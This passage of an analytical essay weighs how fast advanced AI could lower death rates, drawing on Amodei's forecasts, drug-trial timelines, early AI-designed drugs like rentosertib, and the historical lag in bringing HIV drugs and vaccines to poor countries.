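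The COVID-19 vaccines are a larger example. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) estimated that the vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year of use, based on officially reported COVID-19 deaths. The estimate is 19.8 million when based on excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number. If the vaccines had arrived a year later, nobody would have had them during that year, so these figures are also a rough toll for a one-year delay. The final toll would probably have been somewhat lower, because more survivors would have had immunity from infection by the time the vaccines came.

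The study also estimates the effect of unequal distribution, which kept people in low-income countries waiting for vaccines that already existed. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, aimed to cover 20% of each country's population. If every low-income country had reached that target by the end of 2021, vaccines would have prevented an estimated 45% more deaths in those countries.

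Watson's team knew how well the vaccines worked and had data on doses given and deaths. They still had to model the world without vaccines, and their two ways of counting COVID-19 deaths gave results more than a third apart. For AI, researchers would also have to forecast what the treatments would be, when they would arrive, how they would spread and how much medicine would progress without them. Gieringer's estimates differ by a factor of nearly six even though he studied existing drugs, so the tenfold range in the worked example may well be too narrow.

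## How fast could advanced AI bring death rates down?

Advanced AI could probably find promising treatments much faster than human researchers. Death rates would fall only later, once doctors had tested those treatments on people and given them to millions of patients. Optimists expect most of this to happen within ten years of such AI arriving. At today's pace, human trials and approval alone take about ten and a half years, and much of that time is spent waiting to see what a drug does to the body. Their forecast therefore depends heavily on how much AI could shorten that wait.

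### Amodei's forecast

Amodei made the best-known optimistic case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), two years before he called for a slowdown. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks and runs at 10 to 100 times human speed. Millions of copies could work on separate problems or together. He predicts that such AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. That period begins when this AI exists, which he thought could be as early as 2026.

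Many biologists doubt that AI can do much more than analyse existing data. Amodei replies that he means something closer to a virtual biologist, which would design experiments, direct laboratory robots or human technicians, and invent new instruments. He estimates that major discoveries, made about once a year, together drive more than half of progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR, which edits genes.

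He gives several reasons to think that a shortage of talent limits such discoveries. The same few researchers often make several of them. Many came from small projects that nobody expected much of. Many could also have come earlier. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Most don't depend on one another, so millions of AIs could pursue them in parallel. He concludes that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

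Better thinking could have shortened the 25-year delay before researchers showed, in 2012, that they could use CRISPR as a general gene-editing tool. Regulators first approved a treatment based on it in late 2023. Even if AI had removed the whole 25-year delay, most of the eleven years of engineering and testing that followed might have remained.

Amodei forecasts progress in biology, so its effect on death rates has to be estimated. If the worldwide age-adjusted death rate kept falling by about 1.5% a year, 50 years of progress would cut it by about half and 100 years by nearly four fifths. But much of the past decline came from higher incomes, clean water and schooling. If science accounts for only 56% of the decline, as Clancy estimates for life expectancy, 50 years of progress would cut the death rate by about a third and 100 years by 57%. The worked example in the previous section assumes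 that AI could eventually prevent 60% of deaths, which is slightly more than this reading of Amodei's forecast implies.

His predictions for cancer and lifespan would require AI to do more than compress a century of ordinary progress. He expects AI to make it possible to prevent or treat nearly all natural infections, prevent Alzheimer's disease, cure most mental illness and reduce cancer by 95% or more. He notes that cancer death rates have been dropping by about 2% a year, but at that rate a 95% reduction would take almost 150 years. He also suggests that lifespans could double to 150 years, and calls this "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. But at the pre-pandemic pace of about four months a year, another century would add only 34 years, bringing world life expectancy to about 107.

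### What intelligence cannot speed up

Amodei doesn't think that intelligence alone can do everything, and he lists what would hold it back:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells take days to grow, animal experiments take months and human studies take years. Many experiments also have to follow one another, because each depends on the result of the last.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
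- **Complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than we can.
- **Human constraints.** These include the law on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments.
- **The laws of physics.**

He expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, such as cell experiments that replace tests on live animals. The limits are also why he forecasts only a tenfold speed-up. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. More copies of an AI can run more experiments at once, but they still have to wait for the results.

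In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen agrees with much of the essay but predicts slower progress, because he thinks human imperfections and existing laws and institutions will hold AI back more than Amodei expects. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, by contrast, asks how anyone can be confident that there is no way round these limits, when AI would put more thought into each of them than civilisation has ever spent on any topic.

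A commenter on the Planned Obsolescence post suggests that AI might learn to verify that a drug works without testing it on people. Regulators could then relax their rules, or patients could buy the drug in countries that already allow it. This may well happen eventually. But researchers would first have to check simulated trials against the results of real ones, which take years for diseases that progress slowly. So the first generation of treatments would probably still need ordinary trials.

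### From an idea to fewer deaths

A new drug starts with a *target*, usually a protein whose activity seems to drive a disease. Researchers then look for a molecule that acts on the target and test it on animals. Phase I trials check safety and dose in a small group, often of healthy volunteers. Phase II trials test for early signs that the drug helps patients, and phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group.

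According to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, companies typically take three to five years to get from a target to a molecule worth testing. The other early figures below are from *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly. The figures for trials and approval are from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group.

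| Stage | Typical time | Share that pass | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and molecule | 3–5 years | about half | Ideas, chemistry, laboratory tests |
| Animal tests | 1 year | 69% | Animals' response to the drug |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 52% | Recruitment, watching for side effects |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 29% | Recruitment, patients' response |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 58% | Recruitment, patients' response over a longer time |
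| Approval | 1.3 years | 91% | Paperwork and review |

Developing a new drug takes about 15 or 16 years, and only about 8% of drugs that enter phase I trials reach the market. Even if AI did all the work on targets and molecules in a single day, a new drug would still take more than 11 years.

AI could help more by reducing failures. Most drugs that fail in phase II fail because they don't help patients enough. Often the target mattered less than researchers thought. An AI that understood human biology better would choose better targets. Each trial would still take as long, but patients might not have to wait through several failed drugs for one that works. For a disease like Alzheimer's, where researchers have spent decades on drugs that disappointed, choosing better targets could save more time than faster chemistry.

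Amodei also makes a good argument that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and it takes a huge study to tell so small a benefit from chance.

Trial statistics support him. If half the participants get the drug and half a placebo, then by the usual standards researchers need to record about 630 deaths to detect a drug that cuts the death rate by a fifth, but only about 65 to detect one that halves it. In a trial of 3,000 people aged 70, perhaps 60 would die in the first year, so it would take most of a decade to detect the weaker drug's effect and less than two years to detect the stronger one's. A sponsor with enough money could enrol 30,000 people and get an answer on the weaker drug in little more than a year.

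Amodei's example of a fast approval is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which took nine months. He thinks that about a year from start to finish is realistic for drugs that work very well, and that this would leave time for "a few tries" within his 5 to 10 years. But COVID-19 was an unusually easy disease to run a trial on. The main trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine enrolled over 43,000 people, and researchers had to wait for only 170 of them to fall ill, which took a few months because the virus was spreading so widely. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia in healthy 60-year-olds would take longer even if the drug worked perfectly, because hardly anyone in the placebo group would develop dementia for years. Enrolling more people also wouldn't help researchers find side effects that take years to appear any sooner.

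After approval, companies have to make the drug and doctors have to prescribe it. Amodei argues that medicine has an unusually good record at this stage, since people generally use new drugs once they exist. The COVID-19 vaccines prevented millions of deaths in their first year, which shows how fast this stage can go when governments pay for it. But people still die, mostly in poorer countries, when cheap existing remedies would have saved them.

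Bostrom doubts that slightly weaker AI would cut death rates quickly, again because of trials and roll-out. He adds that its benefits outside medicine wouldn't help much either, since most deaths now come from age-related and other medical problems. If the death rate changes dramatically around that time, he thinks it is more likely to rise than fall, through new bioweapons, swarms of autonomous drones or a major war.

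But in his main models, death rates drop to their new level as soon as superintelligence arrives. A superintelligence would presumably design better drugs and trials, but it would also have to find out how its treatments affect people over time. If testing and roll-out took ten years, about 8% of the people alive when it arrived would die in the meantime. His main conclusion would still mostly hold, because he expects each survivor to gain more than a thousand years of life. But for anyone over 80, this wait could matter more than a short delay in building the AI.

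### Results from drugs designed with AI

The drugs that companies have already designed with AI give some idea of which stages of drug development it shortens. That AI was far weaker than the kind Amodei describes, so this evidence can't refute his forecast.

Counts of AI-discovered drugs vary because there is no agreed standard for how much of the work AI must do. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), by Jayatunga and colleagues, found that about 75 had entered human trials by the end of 2023. Of the 24 that had completed phase I, 21 were successful, well above the industry average. Of the 10 that had completed phase II, 4 were successful. If those rates held up and later stages went as usual, about 18% of AI-discovered drugs would reach the market, instead of the usual 8%. But 4 successes out of 10 are compatible with a true phase II success rate anywhere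 from about 12% to 74%.

By autumn 2026 at least two such drugs had reached phase III. The one closer to approval is zasocitinib, a daily pill for psoriasis, a disease that causes inflamed, scaly skin. The Japanese company Takeda bought it from Nimbus Therapeutics for $4 billion. Takeda ran two phase III trials with 1,801 patients in total, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*. The trials compared zasocitinib with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill. These are the results after 16 weeks, from Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026):

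| Share of patients with | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% improvement | 61.3% and 51.9% | 16.8% and 15.9% | 5% and 4% |
| Completely clear skin | 33.4% and 25.2% | 2.9% and 4.3% | 0.7% and 1.1% |

(Each cell gives the results of the two trials in turn.)

These are large effects in large randomised trials. In a separate trial, zasocitinib cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients, over 2.5 times the rate for Bristol Myers Squibb's rival drug Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. Takeda announced in September 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration had accepted its application for review, with a decision due in the first quarter of 2027. If approved, zasocitinib would probably be the first drug designed with AI to reach American patients.

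Zasocitinib is weaker evidence for the optimistic mechanism than its results suggest. It acts on the same protein as Sotyktu, which was already on the market, so the software helped chemists find a better molecule for a known target. Psoriasis also rarely kills, so even a complete cure would hardly change the world's death rate.

Rentosertib is a better test because AI helped find both the target and the molecule, and because the disease it is meant to treat, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is deadly. The disease scars the lungs until patients can no longer breathe properly, and existing drugs slow it but don't reverse it. The drug's developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to identify TNIK, a protein that nobody had previously linked to fibrosis, and then to generate a molecule that blocks it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*,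 getting from the target to a drug candidate took about 18 months, 1.5 to 3.5 years less than the industry norm. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises caution about this figure because it comes from the industry itself.

The best randomised evidence on rentosertib is a phase IIa trial of 71 patients in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes how patients took rentosertib on one of three dosing schedules, or a placebo, for 12 weeks on top of their usual medicines. Each of the four groups had only 17 or 18 patients. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo, though some patients had liver problems.

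The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 ml in those on the placebo. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data, of 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the highest dose and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo. The gap between the groups is about 119 ml, with a rough interval from just below zero to nearly 250 ml, so the drug may work very well or hardly at all. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* calls the 98.4 ml a statistically significant improvement over placebo, but that number is the change from the patients' own starting point.

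Results like these have misled researchers before. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* says only that rentosertib could be a milestone if later trials confirm it works. It also describes bexotegrast, another drug for the same disease, which slowed the loss of lung capacity in a 12-week phase II trial. Pliant Therapeutics, the drug's developer, abandoned a larger trial in 2025 over safety concerns. That year the American company Recursion also dropped REC-994, a drug its AI had matched to a rare disease of the brain's blood vessels, after longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit.

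Rentosertib's phase III trial should give a much clearer answer. Insilico plans to enrol 320 patients, who will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks without knowing which, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). The trial will take place at 47 hospitals in China, and its main measure will be patients' yearly loss of lung capacity, as Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports. Even a clear success on that measure would not directly show that the drug prevents deaths.

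The first patient took a dose in September 2026. The trial's lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval to take another three to four years "under favorable conditions", according to Insilico Medicine (2026). Insilico named the molecule as its candidate in early 2021, when AI had finished most of its part in the design. Patients would therefore wait around nine years from that point to get the drug, six times as long as the discovery work took.

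### Could AI slow ageing?

The largest estimates of the harm from delay depend on the assumption that AI will find a way to treat ageing itself, because curing any one disease adds few years of life.

Bostrom assumes that medicine after superintelligence could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at 0.07%, the rate for a healthy person in their early twenties. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years or so on average (1 divided by 0.0007), and 93% would survive any given century. He calls this conservative because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents, infections and suicides that kill young people.

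The assumption requires much more than stopping ageing. A drug that stopped ageing completely would keep a 70-year-old's yearly risk of death where it is now. Coey (2026), in an essay on how people would spend their money in a world with safe advanced AI, estimates that such a person would have about 50 years left instead of 15. Even so, the number of deaths each year would hardly change at first, because old people would stay as frail as they are now. To reach 1,400 years, medicine would have to make old bodies young again and keep them that way.

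Biologists have fairly good evidence that the pace of ageing can vary, so no law of nature seems to fix the human rate. Kuruc and Manley explain that species differ greatly in how well their bodies repair damaged cells. Healthy lifespans differ more than a hundredfold among mammals alone. Naked mole-rats stay healthy for ten times as long as most other rodents, and Greenland sharks live for hundreds of years. An isolated population of opossums that faced fewer predators evolved to age more slowly within a few thousand years.

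But evolution had thousands of years and could change an animal's whole development, while a drug has to work in an adult whose body has already accumulated damage. The gains from drugs are also much smaller than the differences between species. According to Coey, rapamycin extended lifespan by about 10%, the strongest result in a large American programme of mouse experiments. Kuruc and Manley's figure of 25% was for healthy lifespan. Amodei says existing drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%. Even if a 10% gain carried over fully to humans, it would add only seven or eight years.

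Gains in mice might not carry over to humans. Kuruc and Manley acknowledge that humans already repair their cells far better than mice do, so there may be less left to improve. Studies in animals closer to us have had mixed results. Two American teams kept rhesus monkeys on restricted diets for more than 20 years, and only one found a clear gain in survival.

Researchers also disagree about how well they understand ageing. In a survey that Kuruc and Manley cite, fewer than half of experts in the biology of ageing agreed moderately or strongly that the field understands the basic mechanisms of ageing relatively well. Kuruc and Manley compare this with knowledge of infectious disease in the mid-nineteenth century, when nobody could tell whether a remedy was possible. Research then helped to double life expectancy in little more than a century. The comparison is a good reason to fund the research,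 but it gives little indication of whether AI would need five years or fifty years.

Anti-ageing drugs are particularly hard to test. Amodei's argument that strong drugs need only short trials applies much less well to them, because the benefit of slower ageing starts at zero and grows over time. An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years, so even if a drug stopped ageing completely, the treated group's death rate would be only about 8% lower than the placebo group's after one year, and 50% lower after eight. A drug that reversed ageing could show its effect much sooner, but there is far less evidence from animals that ageing can be reversed than that it can be slowed.

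Researchers could avoid the wait if they had a reliable measure of ageing that changed within months, and Amodei guesses that this is the most important missing piece. Several existing *ageing clocks* estimate a person's biological age from markers in blood or tissue, and Insilico Medicine reports that rentosertib lowered biological age on six of them. But a drug could change the markers without slowing the damage that kills people. To rule this out, researchers would need at least one long study showing that people whose biological age fell on a drug also lived longer. AI could help find better markers, but researchers would still need data on deaths and survival times to check them.

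Many demographers doubt that radical life extension will come this century. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues found that gains in life expectancy generally slowed between 1990 and 2019 in the places with the longest-lived populations and in the United States. They think it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men will reach 100 unless medicine can markedly slow ageing. Saving a newborn adds about 80 years of life, but few children die in rich countries, so further gains have to come from extending the lives of old people, who already face a high risk of dying from other causes.

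Other demographers distrust such limits. Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed in *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002) that women's life expectancy in the leading country had risen by about three months a year for 160 years. Experts had repeatedly announced a ceiling, and life expectancy had soon passed it. But even if that trend continued, it would add only 25 years in a century. Olshansky's argument is therefore a strong reply to Amodei's claim that a lifespan of 150 is on trend. It is a weaker reply to Bostrom, because Olshansky makes an exception for treatments that slow ageing, and Bostrom assumes that superintelligence will find them.

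Amodei also raises the possibility of *escape velocity*, in which each new treatment keeps people alive long enough to receive the next one. He thinks this might let most people alive today live as long as they want once lifespans reach 150, though biology may not allow it. If escape velocity is possible, the timing of treatments would matter a great deal. A modest drug that gave an 80-year-old ten more years could let that person live centuries longer, but only if a better one arrived within those ten years.

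Coey thinks AI might make radical life extension possible, but he expects it to be very expensive, so that people would spend a growing share of their income on it. He cites an economic model by Hall and Jones in which the optimal share of US national income to spend on health could exceed 30% by mid-century, compared with about 18% spent now. A treatment that expensive would lower death rates first among the people and countries that could afford it.

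## Would the gains reach the world's poorest people in time?

Some of the gains would reach the world's poorest people, but probably late. New medicines have typically taken one to two decades to come into use in low-income countries. The few that arrived sooner did so because companies allowed cheap copies and donors paid for them. Economists who model AI's effect on growth expect poor countries to gain too, though perhaps only half as much as rich ones.

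A slow roll-out makes the toll of a delay smaller only if fewer deaths are left to prevent by the time the benefit arrives. Suppose the death rate of children under five keeps falling at its average pace since 1990, roughly 2.7% a year. A treatment that could prevent a million child deaths a year today could then prevent about 760,000 a year if it arrived in ten years, 580,000 in 20 years, and 440,000 in 30 years. The toll of a one-year delay would shrink in the same proportion. Aid could shrink it sooner, since most of these children die of things that cheap existing measures prevent.

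Some diseases, however, are killing more people over time, such as heart disease and stroke in lower-middle-income countries. A heart drug that arrived 20 years late might be able to save more people there than it could today, so each year of delay would lead to more deaths.

### HIV treatment

Doctors in rich countries have had an effective combination of three HIV drugs since late 1996. *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa* (Ford, Calmy and Mills, 2011) reports that the combination cost about $10,000 per patient a year, and that UN agencies, academics and major donors argued that poor countries should spend their money on prevention instead. In 2002, only about 50,000 of the 4 million Africans who urgently needed the drugs could get them, according to the United Nations' *Global AIDS treatment drive takes off*.

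By then the price had collapsed. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered the treatment for $350 a year, as *A Revolution in Treatment for Hepatitis C Infection* describes. Brand-name manufacturers followed, cutting their price for the most common combination from $10,439 in June 2000 to $727 in September 2001, according to *HIV Treatment as Prevention*.

Large-scale HIV treatment in poorer countries started in 2003, when donors set up new funds to pay for it. The number of people on treatment there rose from 400,000 that year to about a million in 2005 and three million in 2007, according to AVAC's *A Target That Worked*. *Antiretrovirals for low income countries* reports that it was over eight million by the end of 2011, or 54% of those eligible. Treatment therefore reached half of the eligible patients in poorer countries about 15 years after it began in rich ones.

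A shortage of doctors, as well as money, limited treatment. Malawi had one-hundredth as many doctors per person as the United States, so a treatment that required specialists could not have reached most patients there. Ford and colleagues describe how health services let nurses manage routine care and switched to simple pills that combined several drugs. Randomised trials later confirmed that nurses managed routine care as well as doctors did.

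AIDS deaths worldwide peaked at 2.1 million in 2004, eight years after the treatment became available in rich countries. They have since fallen to about 570,000 a year, and 78% of people with HIV now receive treatment, according to UNAIDS's *Global HIV & AIDS statistics* (2026).

### Vaccines

Brooks, Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Implementing new health interventions in developing countries*, measured how long countries took to start using four childhood vaccines and three malaria tools after regulators first approved them. No low-income country started using any of the vaccines within five years of approval, and after ten years an average of 4% had.

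Low-income countries that adopted the hepatitis B vaccine did so an average of 21 years after its approval. For the Hib vaccine, which protects against a form of meningitis and pneumonia, the average was 19 years. Rich countries were slow too, taking 13 and 9 years respectively, so poverty accounts for only eight to ten years of the wait. These averages understate the delay, because a country counts as having adopted a vaccine when its first children get it, even if most others go without.

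The vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, shows the harm such a wait can do. European regulators approved it in 2006 and the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended it for every country in 2009, but by March 2011 no low-income country was using it. *Global rotavirus vaccine introductions and coverage* (Abou-Nader, Sauer and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that the virus killed 215,000 children in 2013, 92% of them in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

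Poor countries then overtook rich ones in introducing the rotavirus vaccine. According to *Status of New Vaccine Introduction*, three quarters of low-income countries had introduced it by 2021, compared with about half of high-income countries, where the virus rarely kills. Rich countries are ahead, as usual, with the vaccine against HPV, the virus behind most cervical cancer. 71% of low-income countries still lacked it, compared with 12% of high-income ones. It is harder to deliver because health workers give it to adolescents, who don't come in for regular visits as babies do.

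Much of this progress depended on Gavi, an international alliance founded in 2000 that helps poor countries buy vaccines. *Assessing vaccine introduction and uptake timelines in Gavi-supported countries* (Luthra, Zimmermann Jin and colleagues, 2021) found a median of 5.4 years between a vaccine's first licence and its first use in any country that Gavi supports. Coverage across these countries then took about six more years to reach half the target, which was each country's existing coverage with a basic infant vaccine. But a vaccine against a type of meningitis common in Africa reached its first country seven months after it was licensed. WHO's experts had recommended it before it had a licence, and WHO confirmed its quality soon after.

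### When a later invention costs the poor nothing

The usual formula for the toll of a delay assumes that if AI arrives a year later, the whole roll-out happens a year later. That is reasonable for a rich country that buys new drugs as soon as they are available, but the history of Gavi gives reason to doubt it for a country that is waiting for someone else to pay.

Regulators approved the hepatitis B vaccine in 1982, but it was still virtually absent from the vaccination programmes of most poorer countries when Gavi was formed, according to *Charting the evolution of approaches employed by the Global Alliance for Vaccines*. If regulators had approved it a year later, most of those countries would probably have started using it at about the same time, so the delay would have done them almost no harm.

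A delay can still hurt the poor. When donors are ready to buy a new medicine at once, every year of delay in inventing it is a year in which poor patients go without. A delay in AI would therefore harm the poorest people more as the world gets better at distributing medicine.

### Lenacapavir

Lenacapavir is the best recent evidence that the wait can be short. The injection protects people from HIV for six months and is nearly 100% effective. American regulators approved it in June 2025, and Eswatini and Zambia received their first shipments that November. The head of Gilead Sciences, which developed the drug, said this was the first time a new HIV medicine had reached sub-Saharan Africa in the same year as its American approval (The Independent, *Eswatini is the first African country to get twice-yearly HIV prevention shot*).

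Gilead's HIV prevention drug lenacapavir costs more than $28,000 a year in the United States. Eight months before the drug was approved there, Gilead licensed six companies to make generic copies for poorer countries without paying royalties. The first generic doses reached Zambia in November 2026 at an expected price of $40 per person a year, according to WPXI's *A generic HIV prevention drug arrives in Zambia*. That was about 17 months after the American approval. Generic versions of new medicines normally take five to ten years to reach developing countries, according to *A Historic Year for HIV Prevention. A Dangerous Year for HIV Funding*, from the South African health publication Bhekisisa.

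The injection has been slower to reach people than to reach countries. In May 2026 the Clinton Health Access Initiative (2026), which helps governments introduce new medicines, expected more than 600,000 people in ten African countries to start lenacapavir that year. By the end of November only 189,000 had, just over half of them in South Africa. According to the website Positively Positive (2026), UNAIDS estimates that 20 million people need preventive HIV medicine, so the injection had reached fewer than one in a hundred of them.

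The official targets are modest too. The United States and the Global Fund, which pays for much of the world's HIV medicine, aim to reach three million people with long-acting HIV prevention by the end of 2028 (The Global Fund, *U.S. and Global Fund Expand Commitment to Long-Acting HIV Prevention*, 2026). The earlier target was two million, and UNAIDS modelling suggested that meeting it would prevent just 50,000 of a potential 3.8 million infections (Health-e News, *Twice-Yearly HIV Prevention Shot Priced At $40*, 2025).

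| Benefit | First approval or use | Spread in poorer countries |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B vaccine | 1982 | Low-income countries that adopted it started 21 years later on average |
| HIV combination therapy | 1996 | 54% of eligible people on treatment after 15 years |
| Artemisinin-based malaria drugs | 1999 | 70% of low-income countries had started after 10 years |
| Rotavirus vaccine | 2006 | No low-income country had started after 5 years; 75% had after 15 |
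| Lenacapavir for HIV prevention | 2025 | First countries after 5 months; under 1% of people in need after 17 months |

### What made the fast cases fast

Generic licences are the surest way to lower prices. Lower prices helped in almost every case, but they were seldom enough without donors. HIV drugs became affordable in 2001, yet treatment spread widely only when large sums of foreign money arrived after 2003.

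Urgency can also speed up adoption. Brooks and colleagues think countries adopted the new malaria drugs quickly because the parasite was becoming resistant to the old ones. They also found that countries started using a new product about twice as fast once WHO had first recommended it, but that recommendation took nearly six years on average. Preparing the recommendation before the product is approved, as WHO did for the meningitis vaccine, costs little and could save years.

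Companies may also have learned from the fight over HIV drugs. In 2014, soon after its new hepatitis C drugs were approved, Gilead offered them to Egypt for $900 per course, 99% below the American price. It acted even earlier with the HIV drug lenacapavir. Its chief executive says in Health Policy Watch's *One Million More People to Get HIV ‘Miracle’ Drug Lenacapavir* that the company signed the licences and handed over the technology within two weeks of getting the trial results.

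Drugs designed with AI may not follow the same path. Most people at risk of HIV live in countries that could never have paid the American price, so Gilead gave up little revenue by licensing cheap copies there. A treatment for ageing would have wealthy customers in almost every country, so its manufacturer would lose more revenue to generic copies, especially in middle-income countries. Even the lenacapavir licence excludes some countries with many HIV infections. There is also no fund the size of Gavi or the Global Fund to pay for treating heart disease and cancer.

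Mobile phones spread without any of this help. The first commercial networks opened around 1980. Poor countries still had hardly any mobile phones in 2000, but by the mid-2010s they had more than one subscription for every two people. Customers could buy a cheap handset and pay for calls in small amounts, without going to a clinic. If AI's benefits come mostly as information on a phone, they could spread in much the same way.

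### Forecasts of growth

AI could also help the poor by raising their incomes, whether or not it produces new medicine. Economists agree that such growth is possible but disagree widely about how much to expect. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) gives estimates, mostly for the United States, ranging from 0.07 to about 1 percentage point of added annual productivity growth. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), has said AI could add 0.8 percentage points to world growth, according to The Pioneer's *AI could lift global growth by 0.8%, says IMF Chief* (2026).

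The World Bank also calculates what would happen if productivity growth rose by 0.6 percentage points, by 1 point, or to 2.7% a year, matching the best decade on record. But it assumes the same gain everywhere, an assumption it calls "especially optimistic" for developing economies. About 60% of jobs in advanced economies involve work that AI could affect, compared with 26% in low-income countries, where far more people farm or trade on the street.

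*The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), estimates that AI could boost growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would narrow the gap but probably not close it. *L’IA et les divergences mondiales de productivité* points out that poor countries have young workforces and can borrow knowledge from abroad, though it warns that their structural weaknesses could outweigh these advantages.

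Suppose AI adds one percentage point to annual growth in rich countries and half a point in poor ones. After 14 years, incomes would be about 15% higher in rich countries and 7% higher in poor ones than they would have been without AI. For someone living on $3 a day, a 7% gain is only about 20 cents a day. Inequality between countries would have grown, but people in poor countries would still be better off. The cost of delay to them depends on that 7%, however much rich countries gain.

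These forecasts all treat AI as a technology comparable to electricity or computers, rather than as the advanced AI this debate is about. If AI could do most of the mental work that skilled people do, rich countries might grow far faster, but the jobs that poor countries depend on might also disappear far faster.

### From growth to poverty

How much economic growth reduces poverty varies widely. The economist Martin Ravallion estimated in 2001 that when average household income in a developing country grows by 1%, the poverty rate falls by between 0.6% and 3.5%. A common rule of thumb is 2%. The effect tends to be smaller in very unequal countries, where the poor receive less of each extra dollar.

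These figures can be used to estimate roughly how many people a delay would keep in poverty. If AI would add half a percentage point to annual growth in poor countries, a one-year delay would leave incomes there half a percent lower in each later year. By the rule of thumb, the number of people in extreme poverty would then be about 1% higher. Roughly 800 million people live below the World Bank's line of $3 a day, so about 8 million more people would be in poverty at any one time, or 2 to 14 million using Ravallion's range. That number would shrink as other growth reduced poverty. The estimate is also probably too high for Africa, where growth has often done less for the poor than it did in East Asia.

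### How AI could leave poor countries behind

So far, the money from AI has gone to a small group of countries. Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026) reports that the economies of South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia and Thailand, which export AI hardware, beat the IMF's forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points in early 2026. The rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points, partly because of war. The outlook worsened for low-income countries with little exposure to AI.

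The World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, warned that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries if developing economies lack the conditions to benefit from it (Axios, *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity*, 2026). The 24 poorest economies have less than 0.1% of the world's data-centre capacity. This affects who earns the profits and collects the taxes more than who can use AI, because someone in Niger can use AI that runs in a European data centre.

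Lack of internet access or electricity is a greater obstacle for users. Only one in four people in low-income countries used the internet in 2022. Some 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity at home, so even a free AI model is of little direct use to many of them.

Lost export jobs could do the most harm, because they could leave people poorer than they would have been without AI. Many countries have escaped poverty by selling cheap labour to richer ones, first in clothing factories and later in call centres and offices. In one study that the World Bank cites, AI assistance made customer-support workers in the Philippines 15% more productive. Their country gains if AI only assists them, but the jobs may disappear if AI answers the calls itself, and robots could replace factory workers in the same way. A delay in AI would reduce poverty for a time in countries that would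 otherwise lose more from the missing jobs than they gained from cheaper goods and services.

The United Nations Development Programme warns in *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) that unmanaged AI could reverse the long narrowing of the gap between countries. So far, though, most of the export jobs still exist.

### Who uses AI today

Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) estimates that 27.5% of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global North used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. In the first half of 2025 the figures were 22.9% and 13.1%, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026). The gap grew from about 10 percentage points to 12 in less than a year, but use grew by nearly the same proportion in both groups, 20% in the North and 18% in the South. This pattern is common early in the spread of a technology,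 and we can't infer from it whether the South will catch up.

The Global South also includes middle-income countries such as Brazil, so its average overstates how much the poorest use AI. In most of sub-Saharan Africa, less than 10% of working-age people use it, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* puts the share near 5% in many low-income countries and at two in three people in some rich ones. It also reports that nearly 70% of AI's 1.2 billion users live in developing countries, but those countries have well over 80% of the world's people. Low-income countries have nearly a tenth of the world's population but account for less than 1% of ChatGPT use.

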